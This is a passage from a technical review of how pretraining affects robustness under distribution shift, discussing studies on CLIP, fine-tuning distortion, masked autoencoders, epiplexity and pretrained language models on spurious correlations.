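- Label shift: a random half of the classes supplies 20% of the training images and 80% of the test images.

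The other two are out-of-support:

- Unseen tint: only the test images have tints.
- Flip: the test images are upside down.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared a vision transformer trained from scratch with two pretrained ones, CLIP and a model pretrained on labelled images. The pretrained models had a good deal of effective robustness to the out-of-support shifts but almost none to the in-support ones. Changing the strength of the biases made no difference, except when the spurious tint was at its strongest. At that strength, 90% of the training images had their class's tint, and the pretrained models gained some effective robustness. They suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare in training that the shift was close to an out-of-support one.

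The result also depends on how far fine-tuning goes. Before any fine-tuning, CLIP can classify images from the class names, and it has not yet learned the biased tints. Fine-tuning it with a low learning rate or for only a few passes through the data preserved substantial effective robustness to the spurious tint, but lowered accuracy on both the original and the shifted images. The rule therefore applies to models fine-tuned for the best in-distribution accuracy.

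For natural shifts, the researchers split the shifted images into in-support and out-of-support sets, counting an image as out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely under the original distribution as under the shifted one. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pretrained networks had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. The gap remained after the researchers reweighted the images so that both sets were equally difficult for networks trained from scratch.

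These splits are weaker evidence than the artificial shifts. Only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as in-support, and with so few images an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. On ImageNetV2, the method marked 8,080 of 10,000 images as out-of-support, yet pretraining hardly helped on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that ImageNetV2 looks much like ImageNet, so networks probably fail there because the images are harder, not because they are unfamiliar. This is plausible, but it means that we can't predict whether pretraining will help on an image just from its being marked out-of-support.

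### Sixty-four edited portraits

If pretraining enables a model to extrapolate, the fine-tuning set can be small and lack variety as long as it is unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, where 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. They took 32 portraits of women and used an image generator to change blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond, keeping only the changes inside the hair region. In the resulting set of 64 originals and edited copies, little besides hair colour could predict the label.

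A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. The same model fine-tuned on the 64 images was more robust and still had high accuracy. Networks trained from scratch on edited portraits were also robust relative to their accuracy, but they needed many more images to reach a comparable accuracy. The pretrained model was also better at classifying men, although the 64 images included no men.

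The researchers used more than 64 images in all, because they chose the learning rate by training on 32 sets drawn from a pool of 16,000. A set of 64 unedited portraits of women, half of them blond, also produced an accurate and robust model, although the edited portraits worked better. Part of the gain from the edited portraits may therefore come from balancing the classes, which also raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA for networks trained from scratch.

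*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives separate evidence that changing the training images can remove a bias. On Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 training images, training on counterfactual images improved worst-group accuracy by 12% over standard training.

### Adding p(x) without adding data

Pretraining usually gives a network both an additional objective and additional data. Li and colleagues changed only the objective in an experiment on CivilComments, to test whether modelling p(x) teaches a network better features in general, as generative pretraining is supposed to do. They moved the label token to the end of the text, so that the network modelled p(x) as well as the label. With the same architecture, number of parameters and training comments, adding p(x) to the label-only objective changed in-distribution accuracy only from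 91.4% to 91.7% and worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 35.4%. Modelling p(x|y) gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%.

Modelling the inputs of a biased dataset did not remove its bias, which agrees with the rule. The experiment also separates learning the distribution of the comments from using it to classify them, since only the model of p(x|y) does both. That model may do better partly because it treats rare and common classes equally, but this does not affect the comparison between the other two models, because both output p(y|x).

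However, the experiment covers a single dataset, and the network learned both objectives together instead of one after the other, so it provides little evidence about pretraining on a much broader collection of text. The CivilComments results of Kasa and colleagues are also less clear-cut. Their large pseudo-generative GPT-2 beat BERT in the worst group, but the two models differ in architecture as well as objective.

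### How fine-tuning can undo pretraining

In a network with several layers, fine-tuning can make good pretrained features less useful. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with linear probing, which trains only the last layer (the head).

In Kumar and colleagues' theoretical model, a matrix B turns the input x into features and a head v turns the features into a prediction, v·Bx. As in logistic regression, B can change only in directions spanned by the training inputs. If u is perpendicular to every training input, its features Bu stay as they were after pretraining. The features of the training inputs do change, and the head adapts to the changed features. On an input outside the training subspace, the adapted head is then applied to the old features.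 They call this feature distortion.

For example, suppose the right answer is y = x₁ + x₂ and the network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is the correct feature, and all the training inputs have x₂ = 0.

- Linear probing finds v = 1, which is correct for every input.
- Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, and training ends when v·b₁ = 1. This gives v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The training error is zero, but b₂ is still 1, so the prediction for x = (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1.
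- If linear probing comes first, fine-tuning starts from v = 1 with no training error, so nothing changes.

Stopping early does not help in this example, because v moves steadily closer to 1 throughout training, rising from 0 to 0.79. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks with more input dimensions than the training data span. If the pretrained features are good enough and the test inputs extend beyond the training subspace, the out-of-distribution error of fine-tuning stays above a positive bound throughout training. As the features approach the ideal ones, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. On in-distribution data, fine-tuning does better than linear probing when the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them.

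They then tested deep networks on ten distribution shifts. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The exceptions were ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which both closely imitate the original test data. A large part of the average difference comes from DomainNet, where networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Linear probing was 24 points better there, and about 5 points better on average over the other nine.

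Two further tests support the theory. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. The theory also assumes good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network on Living-17, fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the shifted images, at 71% against 66%.

The direct measurement of distortion is less convincing. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but under the linear theory, features outside the training subspace should not move at all. Linear probing before fine-tuning reduced both movements to about a twentieth of their size, which agrees better with the theory.

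These results do not show that linear probing removes shortcuts. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it before full fine-tuning, it brought no additional effective robustness on their in-support shifts. Kumar and colleagues used networks from CLIP and from versions of MoCo, which learns to recognise altered copies of the same image, so their experiments did not involve generative pretraining.

### What fine-tuning should preserve

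*FACT* (2026) applies the idea of feature distortion to projects that can label only a few examples, and argues that full fine-tuning is not ideal for them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' result with the 64 portraits does not necessarily contradict this. They updated the whole network, but they set the initial head from the class names "blond" and "non-blond", so it needed less adjustment than a random head would have.

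Recent papers disagree about which property of the pretrained network fine-tuning should preserve. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) found that staying close to the pretrained weights, features or raw outputs does not always improve robustness, and that the effect depends on the architecture. Its method keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the pretrained model's on simulated out-of-distribution inputs. The paper reports consistent gains in and out of distribution across several CLIP models.

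*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) argues for combining three conditions: weights close to the pretrained ones, a loss that rises only slowly around the solution, and features that stay stable under a shift. According to the paper, methods that train CLIP to resist adversarial perturbations can keep the features stable but move the weights far from their pretrained values, which lowers out-of-distribution accuracy.

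Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of an image, could also explain why pretraining helps. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) tested this by changing the attention structure of vision transformers by up to half as much as it differs between two standard training methods. Effective robustness did not change with attention structure, which is evidence against this explanation.

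Freezing the network avoids distortion, but a linear probe can still rely on a spurious feature if the frozen features include it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tries to reduce this reliance by whitening the features before training the head, so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening improved two methods of retraining the head on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it lowered accuracy averaged over the groups by up to 0.8 points in some comparisons.

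The paper also found much higher worst-group accuracy with DeBERTa-v3 than with the older BERT on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Both are pretrained language models, so the choice of pretrained model can matter even when the fine-tuning data are biased. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the higher accuracy.

Some transformers need no fine-tuning because they can learn a task from examples in the prompt. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, analysed such models for regression. They assume that pretraining draws tasks from a distribution π and that use draws them from another distribution, μ. If the true regression functions and the model's predictions never exceed R in size, the model's expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at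 most

4R √[ (χ²(μ, π) + 1) · E ] + 2D.

Here E measures how far the transformer falls short of the best possible predictor on pretraining tasks. D is that predictor's average squared error on the new tasks, and χ² measures how much the mix of tasks has changed.

If a type of task made up 1% of pretraining but makes up all of the tasks at test time, with nothing else changed, χ² + 1 is 100 and the first term grows tenfold. More pretraining data and a larger transformer can offset this growth by reducing E. But if a type of task never occurred in pretraining, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless. The theorem also assumes that the examples in the prompt come from the same distribution as the question, so it doesn't apply when the examples are biased.

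### Shifts that are both biased and new

Many real shifts combine a bias in the training data with new kinds of input. In FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, the training data date from 2002 to 2012 and the test data from 2016 and 2017, and some regions are rare in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined CLIP pretraining with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on data that give every group equal weight. Each method gave some effective robustness, and together they gave more. The two methods also corrected errors on largely different images.

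One would expect this if pretraining helps with later years and reweighting helps with rare regions. But the researchers retrained the last layer on the benchmark's out-of-distribution validation set, so reweighting may also have helped by exposing the model to data more like the test set.

They removed this ambiguity in an artificial version of CIFAR-10. In training, 80% of the images had a tint specific to their class and the rest had a random one. In the test, every image had a random tint and a black border, which was absent from training. Pretraining and random tints in training each helped, and combining them gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, though not the highest effective robustness. The images corrected by each method overlapped more than on FMoW, probably because every test image had both difficulties.

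Last-layer retraining is normally used in addition to pretraining. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), for example, starts from ImageNet-pretrained networks for Waterbirds and CelebA and from a pretrained BERT for CivilComments and MultiNLI.

The rule is hardest to apply when the bias itself leaves a group out of the training data. *Invariance Pair Guidance* calls this a perfect spurious correlation. If every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, a cow on sand is outside the support of the training data, so pretraining might help. But the model would fail on that cow because of a bias, which pretraining is not supposed to correct.

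The theorem on starting weights gives a clearer answer. Let s be +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and let b be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In training, s and b are always equal. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, so that the loss has a minimum. Training then makes the weights on s and b add up to 2.2 but leaves the difference between them unchanged.

| Starting weights (shape, background) | Final weights | Score of a cow on sand |
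|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.1, 1.1) | 0, undecided |
| (2, 0) | (2.1, 0.1) | +2, cow |
| (0, 2) | (0.1, 2.1) | −2, camel |

Here pretraining alone determines whether the model relies on the animal or the background. Pretraining can therefore correct a bias when the training data contain no counterexamples, provided it favours the right feature.

According to the theorem, even one photograph of a cow on sand would end this influence, because the inputs would then span both dimensions and the data would determine both weights. In practice, the influence can last much longer. If one photograph in a thousand breaks the pattern, gradient descent corrects the difference between the weights roughly a thousand times more slowly than their sum, so training may stop long before the difference is corrected. This could explain why pretraining helped when 90% of the ImageNet images had their class's tint.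 There is similar evidence from language models that learn from rare counterexamples.

Pretraining can also bias a model towards the wrong feature. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a network pretrained on ImageNet, where "tennis ball" is a class, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, where it is not. The network remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in images, whereas one trained only on CIFAR-10 was not very sensitive to them.

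A pretrained model can also pick up a bias from another model's labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied strong pretrained models fine-tuned on labels from a weaker model. Some group may be rare in the weaker model's training data, and may also be rare in the inputs it labels. When the stronger model fails to improve on the weaker one, they propose training it again on only the examples about which it is most confident. This gave consistent and substantial improvements without needing group labels.

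## Whether the generative objective or the breadth of the data does the work

A pretrained model has usually learned from a different objective than a model trained from scratch, and from more images and more varied ones. It is also often larger. If it does well on sketches, any of these differences could be the reason. Varied data are a serious alternative to the generative objective as an explanation, because CLIP does not model the distribution of images and still matched the accuracy of the image generator Imagen on altered pictures.

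A fair test of the objective would use the same images, architecture and augmentation for every method, and a similar amount of computation. It would also compare models with similar in-distribution accuracy. Few studies meet all these conditions.

### Four ways to pretrain an image network

Masked autoencoding is the best-known form of generative pretraining for images. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide most of an image and train a network to fill in the rest:

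1. Divide the image into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Remove a random 75% of the patches, which leaves 49.
3. Run an encoder, in this case a vision transformer, on the 49 visible patches.
4. Pass its output to a small decoder, along with a placeholder for each of the 147 missing patches and the position of every patch.
5. Compare the decoder's predicted pixels with the original ones, and adjust both networks to reduce the error.

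If M is the set of missing patches, x_i the true pixels of patch i and x̂_i the predicted ones, the loss is proportional to

Σ_{i∈M} ‖x̂_i − x_i‖².

The squared error is smallest when each prediction is the average of what the missing patch could contain, given the visible patches. The network therefore learns something about p(x), but it cannot calculate an image's likelihood. After pretraining, the developer discards the decoder and fine-tunes the encoder on whole, labelled images.

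The high masking ratio prevents the network from filling each gap by extending nearby lines and textures. Normalising flows reached high likelihoods that way, without representing what a picture shows. When He and colleagues raised the masking ratio to 75%, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder rose from 54.6% to 73.5%.

The main alternatives use other training signals:

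| Pretraining | Training example | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | An image and its class | Predicting the class |
| Contrastive | Two altered copies of an image | Similar features for the two copies, different features for other images |
| Image-text (CLIP) | An image and its caption | Matching each image with its own caption |
| Masked autoencoding | An image with most patches missing | Predicting the missing pixels |

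Only masked autoencoding is generative. Contrastive learning does not need labels either, but it depends heavily on how the developer alters the images, because the network learns to ignore whatever differs between two altered copies of the same image. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, the accuracy of two such methods, BYOL and SimCLR, fell by 13 and 28 points when cropping was the only alteration. A masked autoencoder lost only about one point without any random alterations. If a contrastive model is robust to changes of colour, for example, that may be because its developer chose to vary the colours.

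### Masked autoencoders on shifted ImageNet images

Kaiming He and colleagues compared masked autoencoders with supervised networks of the same architecture, both trained only on the standard ImageNet training set. They fine-tuned the masked autoencoders on the original images and tested all the networks on shifted ones. ImageNet-C, in the last row, contains artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. Each cell gives the masked autoencoder's result, then the supervised network's.

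| Test set | ViT-B (86 million parameters) | ViT-L (304 million) | ViT-H (632 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original | 83.6% / 82.3% | 85.9% / 82.6% | 86.9% / 83.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 35.9% / 27.2% | 57.1% / 29.6% | 68.2% / 33.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 48.3% / 49.4% | 59.9% / 50.9% | 64.4% / 50.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 34.5% / 35.6% | 45.3% / 37.5% | 49.6% / 38.0% |
| ImageNet-C (error score, lower is better) | 51.7 / 45.8 | 41.8 / 42.3 | 33.8 / 41.3 |

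For the two larger architectures, the masked autoencoder did better than the supervised network on all four shifted tests, by as much as 35 points on ImageNet-A. For the smallest, the supervised network did better on three of the four. Both were trained on the same data, so breadth of data cannot explain the gains of the large masked autoencoders.

It is less clear that the gains are effective robustness. The smallest masked autoencoder and the largest supervised network have almost the same accuracy on the original images, 83.6% and 83.1%, so they can be compared directly. The masked autoencoder was 2.8 points better on ImageNet-A, but 2.0 points worse on ImageNet-R and 3.5 points worse on sketches, and its error score on ImageNet-C was 10 points higher. At this level of accuracy, masked autoencoding does not seem to make a network generally more robust. No supervised network in this comparison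 matches the accuracy of the larger masked autoencoders, so their results could reflect either greater robustness or better classification.

The masked autoencoders also made more passes through the images, with 1,600 in pretraining and 50 to 100 in fine-tuning, compared with 200 or 300 in total for the supervised networks. He and colleagues found that supervised training gained little from larger networks, while masked autoencoding kept improving. The generative objective may therefore help mainly by making it possible to train a large network on a limited set of images.

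The advantage was smaller in the more recent CNS-Bench test, where a masked autoencoder's accuracy fell only 2 points less than a supervised network's.

### What the features contain and what the classifier uses

Fine-tuning changes the pretrained features, so it can hide differences between objectives. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, froze the features instead. They compared four kinds of autoencoder, three contrastive or closely related methods, and supervised training, all with the same training images and augmentation. The autoencoders reconstruct whole images and predate masked autoencoding.

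In one of their datasets, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with an aeroplane. After the shift, the pairing is random and the task is to classify the photograph. Another dataset contains three shapes, each of which always has the same colour in training but a random colour after the shift. The other two datasets are Camelyon17, which contains tissue images, and FMoW, which contains satellite images.

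For each set of frozen features, Shi and colleagues trained one linear head on the original training data and another on a small amount of shifted data. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on shifted data, first with the original head and then with the retrained one. The first figure is calculated from the difference they report between the two heads. The FMoW figures are for the worst group.

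| Frozen features | Digit and photograph | Coloured shapes | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders | 50.6% / 79.9% | 33.4% / 52.5% | 55.2% / 86.9% | 15.5% / 22.8% |
| Contrastive and related | 51.3% / 86.1% | 33.4% / 82.7% | 81.0% / 89.8% | 22.3% / 29.6% |
| Supervised | 50.7% / 51.5% | 33.3% / 44.0% | 79.4% / 86.8% | 28.7% / 35.6% |

The retrained heads show that the objective affects what a network learns. Supervised features contained almost no usable information about the photograph, because the digit was enough to predict every label. Autoencoder features contained a good deal of this information, which supports the premise that a model of the inputs must represent the core features.

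But with the original heads, every method was at chance on both artificial datasets (one half for the photographs and one third for the shapes). The autoencoder's features described the car or the aeroplane, but the classifier trained on them still used the digit. The language model that predicted the label after the text showed the same gap between representing a feature and using it. To benefit from the richer features, a developer needs some data without the bias, such as the shifted examples that Shi and colleagues used.

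The artificial datasets are also extreme, since the spurious feature predicts the training label perfectly. When colour predicted shape less than perfectly, supervised features did about as well as contrastive ones, and autoencoders did much worse than either. On the original FMoW, supervised features did best with either head. Shi and colleagues then selected training images so that an image's source perfectly predicted its label. With retrained heads, autoencoders reached 83.1% on Camelyon17, compared with 73.4% for supervised features. On FMoW, contrastive features reached 26.9%, supervised features 25.7% and autoencoders 18.3%.

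Shi and colleagues also report that accuracy falls less under a shift for the methods that do not use labels. On FMoW, it fell by 5.0 points for autoencoders and 37.7 for supervised training. Adding these falls to the shifted accuracies gives in-distribution accuracies of 27.8% and 73.3%. The autoencoders' fall was small because their accuracy was already low before the shift, and the supervised features were more accurate both before and after it. Shi and colleagues did not compare the falls with the accuracy trend, so the falls are not evidence of effective robustness.

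Contrastive features beat autoencoder features in most of these comparisons, although only autoencoders are generative. Shi and colleagues suggest that reconstruction wastes capacity on fine detail. Results from Kaiming He and colleagues do not entirely fit this explanation. Their masked autoencoders did slightly worse when the target left out the finest detail, and predicting abstract image tokens was no better than predicting pixels normalised within each patch. But these tests measured in-distribution accuracy, and fine detail that helps there could still be harmful under a distribution shift.

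### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Some of the strongest evidence that data matters comes from CLIP, which was unusually robust when it was released. Typical ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible reasons for this robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in classification, and the contrastive loss.

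The number of images was already an unlikely cause, because models trained on different amounts of the same data stay on the same accuracy trend.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For 94% of the images, this text includes the name of the class. The researchers trained a CLIP model on the images and text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same images and their class labels. The CLIP model roughly followed the trend of ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from captions had not made it more robust.

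They also ran the comparison in the other direction, using 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC, a much more varied collection. They trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, then fine-tuned it on labels they obtained by searching the captions for class names. This classifier used no language model but was about as accurate as CLIP trained on the same collection. Across their experiments, large gains in effective robustness came only from changing the training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let a developer use varied images that nobody has labelled.

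One weakness is that the best model trained on ImageNet captions reached just 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, and differences between methods might appear only at higher accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that this work covers low-accuracy models, and treats which difference makes CLIP robust as an open question. Fang and colleagues also did not test a generative objective. Their results show that varied images can produce robustness without one, but a generative objective might still add robustness when the images are the same.

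The large gain on ImageNetV2 seems to conflict with the results of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, whose pretrained networks had little effective robustness there. The results probably differ because Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues cite evidence that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning, so a broad training set may have less influence on the final classifier than on the pretrained model.

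### Breadth and familiarity

A broad training set can improve performance on a shifted test in two ways. It may teach the network features that work on new kinds of image, or it may include images like those in the test. CLIP learned from 400 million web images. If one in 10,000 were a sketch, CLIP would have seen 40,000 sketches, compared with the 50,889 in ImageNet Sketch. Sketches would then be an out-of-support shift for an ImageNet classifier but an in-support one for CLIP.

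The distinction matters for predicting how a model will perform on a kind of image that the web collection lacks, though it hardly matters to someone who needs to recognise sketches. Separating the two effects requires removing sketches and near-copies of the test images from the collection, retraining on the rest, and comparing the result with a model trained on an equally large random sample of the full collection. If the sample were larger, any difference between the models could be due to the amount of data rather than the missing sketches.

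Training on data from the new domain is not always enough either. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added unlabelled data to eight tasks with real shifts, including Camelyon17, FMoW, camera-trap images and CivilComments, and found that methods that use it often failed to help. This result is evidence against the idea that any model of the new inputs will make a classifier robust. Unlabelled images from a new hospital show how its slides look, but not which features indicate a tumour.

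### Epiplexity as a measure of what data can teach

"Breadth" is vague, and neither the number of images nor the number of sources measures it well. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measuring how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from a dataset. They call this quantity epiplexity.

Let X be the dataset and T a limit on computing time. Among all the programs P that can generate such data and calculate their probabilities within the limit, choose the program P* that minimises

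|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data using the program. The epiplexity is |P*|, the length of the best program. The remaining bits, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], are the part of the data that looks random to a learner with this much computation.

A long repeated pattern has low epiplexity because a short program describes it. Random noise also has low epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a short one that assigns every outcome equal probability. Epiplexity is high only if the data has regularities that take a long program to describe, and describing them shortens the encoding of the data by more bits than it adds to the program.

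The same definition applies to predicting labels from images, and it limits how much structure labels can provide. A program that guesses uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is very short and leaves about 10 bits to encode per label, or 12 million bits for 1.2 million images. The best label predictor cannot be much longer than 12 million bits (1.5 megabytes), because its length plus the bits it leaves to encode would then exceed the total for guessing. Images contain far more bits than labels, so a generative model could learn much more structure, depending on how many of those bits are predictable.

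Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the loss curve of a neural network. If P_i is the network before it trains on example Z_i, and P_M is the final network, the estimate is

Σ_i [ log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i) ].

This is roughly the area between the training loss curve and its final value. The invented losses below are in bits per token, and each column covers one million tokens.

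| Data | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pattern | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 million bits |
| Random noise | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Varied text | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 million bits |

The text has the highest estimate because the network keeps improving on it for longest. Finzi and colleagues warn that the estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not give an upper bound, and because it does not guarantee that the implied program runs within the time limit. Their stricter method is usually 2 to 10 times slower. The simple estimate tends to be several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

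### Epiplexity and performance on new tasks

In a chess experiment, Finzi and colleagues kept both the data and the type of objective fixed. They trained transformers to predict game records token by token, with the moves placed either before or after the final board position. Both orders contain the same information, but working out the moves from the final position is harder than the reverse. With enough computation, the version with the position first had higher epiplexity and a higher training loss.

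The researchers then fine-tuned both models on two new tasks. The models did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the one trained with the position first was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. Both had trained on the same games, so the breadth of the data cannot explain this difference. A generative model can therefore learn more useful structure from the same data when its prediction task is harder, even if it predicts the data less well.

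Finzi and colleagues also compared types of data and found that text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess, while small photographs had the lowest. The photographs contained the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was random to the learner, mostly because exact pixel values are unpredictable. The researchers use these results to explain why pretraining on text transfers more widely than pretraining on images. The results could also explain why reconstructing images did not reliably beat other objectives in Shi and colleagues' tests.

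Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good results on any particular task, because the structure in the data may be irrelevant to that task. Epiplexity also does not distinguish core features from spurious ones, which may be harmful. For example, cows usually stand on grass, and a program that includes this regularity describes cow photographs in fewer bits.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the link between epiplexity and later performance more directly, using only text. They trained a separate language model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. Epiplexity correlated with average accuracy on seven other tasks (r = 0.88, p = 0.05), but with only five points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about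 0 to 0.99. The tasks also differ in kind from next-word prediction, so the accuracies measure transfer to new tasks, not effective robustness on the same task.

They next used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training text from another collection. Models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this text averaged 43.3% accuracy on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection. For smaller models, the advantage over the earlier method was only 0.1 percentage points. On the Pile itself, a model trained only on web pages beat one trained on a selection from all the sources, so drawing on more sources does not always help.

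Su and colleagues trained one language model to write text that would raise the epiplexity of another model's training data. When both models started from pretrained GPT-2, the second model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain did not depend on epiplexity. When both models started from random weights, the method made essentially no difference (−0.3 points). The generated text seems to have helped only because the models had already learned from real text.

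## Language models and reward models

Nearly all language models begin with generative pretraining, such as filling in hidden words (BERT) or predicting the next word (GPT-2). Developers then fine-tune the model on a labelled task or describe the task in a prompt. They also turn some language models into reward models, which help train another model by scoring its answers.

### Pretrained transformers and earlier networks

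The early evidence favoured pretraining. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared thirteen models on seven datasets. Most of the older models represented each word by a word embedding, a list of numbers learned from a large text collection. They combined the embeddings by averaging them, with a convolutional network, or with an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. The newer models were transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but learned from about ten times as much text.

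Hendrycks and colleagues mostly compared each model's score on familiar data with its score on shifted data. This comparison can mislead when one test set is harder than the other. An older question-answering model trained on CNN articles scored 39.0% on CNN and 29.7% on the Daily Mail, a drop of 9.3 points. But the same kind of model trained on the Daily Mail scored only 30.8% there. Training on CNN instead of the Daily Mail had therefore lowered the score by about one point, and the rest of the gap came from the Daily Mail questions being harder.

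The table rearranges some of their results to avoid this problem. Each cell gives the score of a model trained on the same source as the test, then the score of a model trained on the other source. The first two rows give accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. In the last two, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and the score is the correlation between its ratings and the correct ones, multiplied by 100.

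| Test set (other source) | LSTM | Convolutional network | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, long amateur reviews (SST-2) | 89.9 / 78.0 | 91.0 / 81.0 | 91.8 / 87.5 | 94.3 / 92.8 |
| SST-2, short expert reviews (IMDb) | 87.5 / 63.7 | 85.3 / 83.0 | 91.9 / 87.6 | 95.6 / 91.0 |
| Video captions (image captions) | 85.9 / 38.3 | 85.0 / 62.0 | 92.4 / 89.5 | 94.9 / 94.3 |
| News sentences (headlines) | 46.7 / −1.9 | 49.8 / 9.8 | 78.8 / 69.9 | 86.8 / 75.5 |

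The transformers lost far less performance than the older networks on captions and news. The results on film reviews are mixed. After training on IMDb, BERT and the convolutional network were almost equally accurate on IMDb, but BERT was 4.6 points better on SST-2. This gap looks like effective robustness, but BERT may simply be better at short reviews, since it was 6.6 points better on SST-2 even when both models had trained on it.

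Some of the other shifts barely affected any model. BERT trained on sentence pairs from telephone conversations scored 81.4% on that genre and 82.3% on pairs from letters. Moving between reviews of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants usually changed accuracy by only a few points, even for the older networks.

The amount of text cannot explain the transformers' advantage, because one set of word embeddings was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied text and the pretraining objective may each explain part of the advantage. Their comparison cannot separate these causes from the effect of the architecture, or from the effect of pretraining almost all of the transformers' weights but only the older networks' word embeddings.

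Pretraining also helped models flag unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2 and treated low confidence in the predicted label as a sign that the text came from another dataset. Averaged over five other datasets, the AUROC was between 0.493 and 0.725 for the older models and between 0.831 and 0.887 for the pretrained transformers. This method uses p(y|x) rather than the likelihood of the text, so it avoids the failures of likelihood on images.

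Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) later found a limit to the advantage when they compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*. After exposure to noisy data, pretrained transformers gave less robust representations than older models.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

These tests shift the source of the text, not a known spurious feature. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied two tasks in which models can use shared words as a shortcut.

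In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, and pairs with many words in common usually have the label "implies". HANS is a test set on which relying on shared words fails. For example, "The nurse who called the doctor left" does not imply "The doctor left", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. The other task, QQP, is to decide whether two questions from Quora are paraphrases, and questions made of the same words usually are. PAWS contains exceptions, such as "Is tea cheaper than coffee?" and "Is coffee cheaper than tea?"

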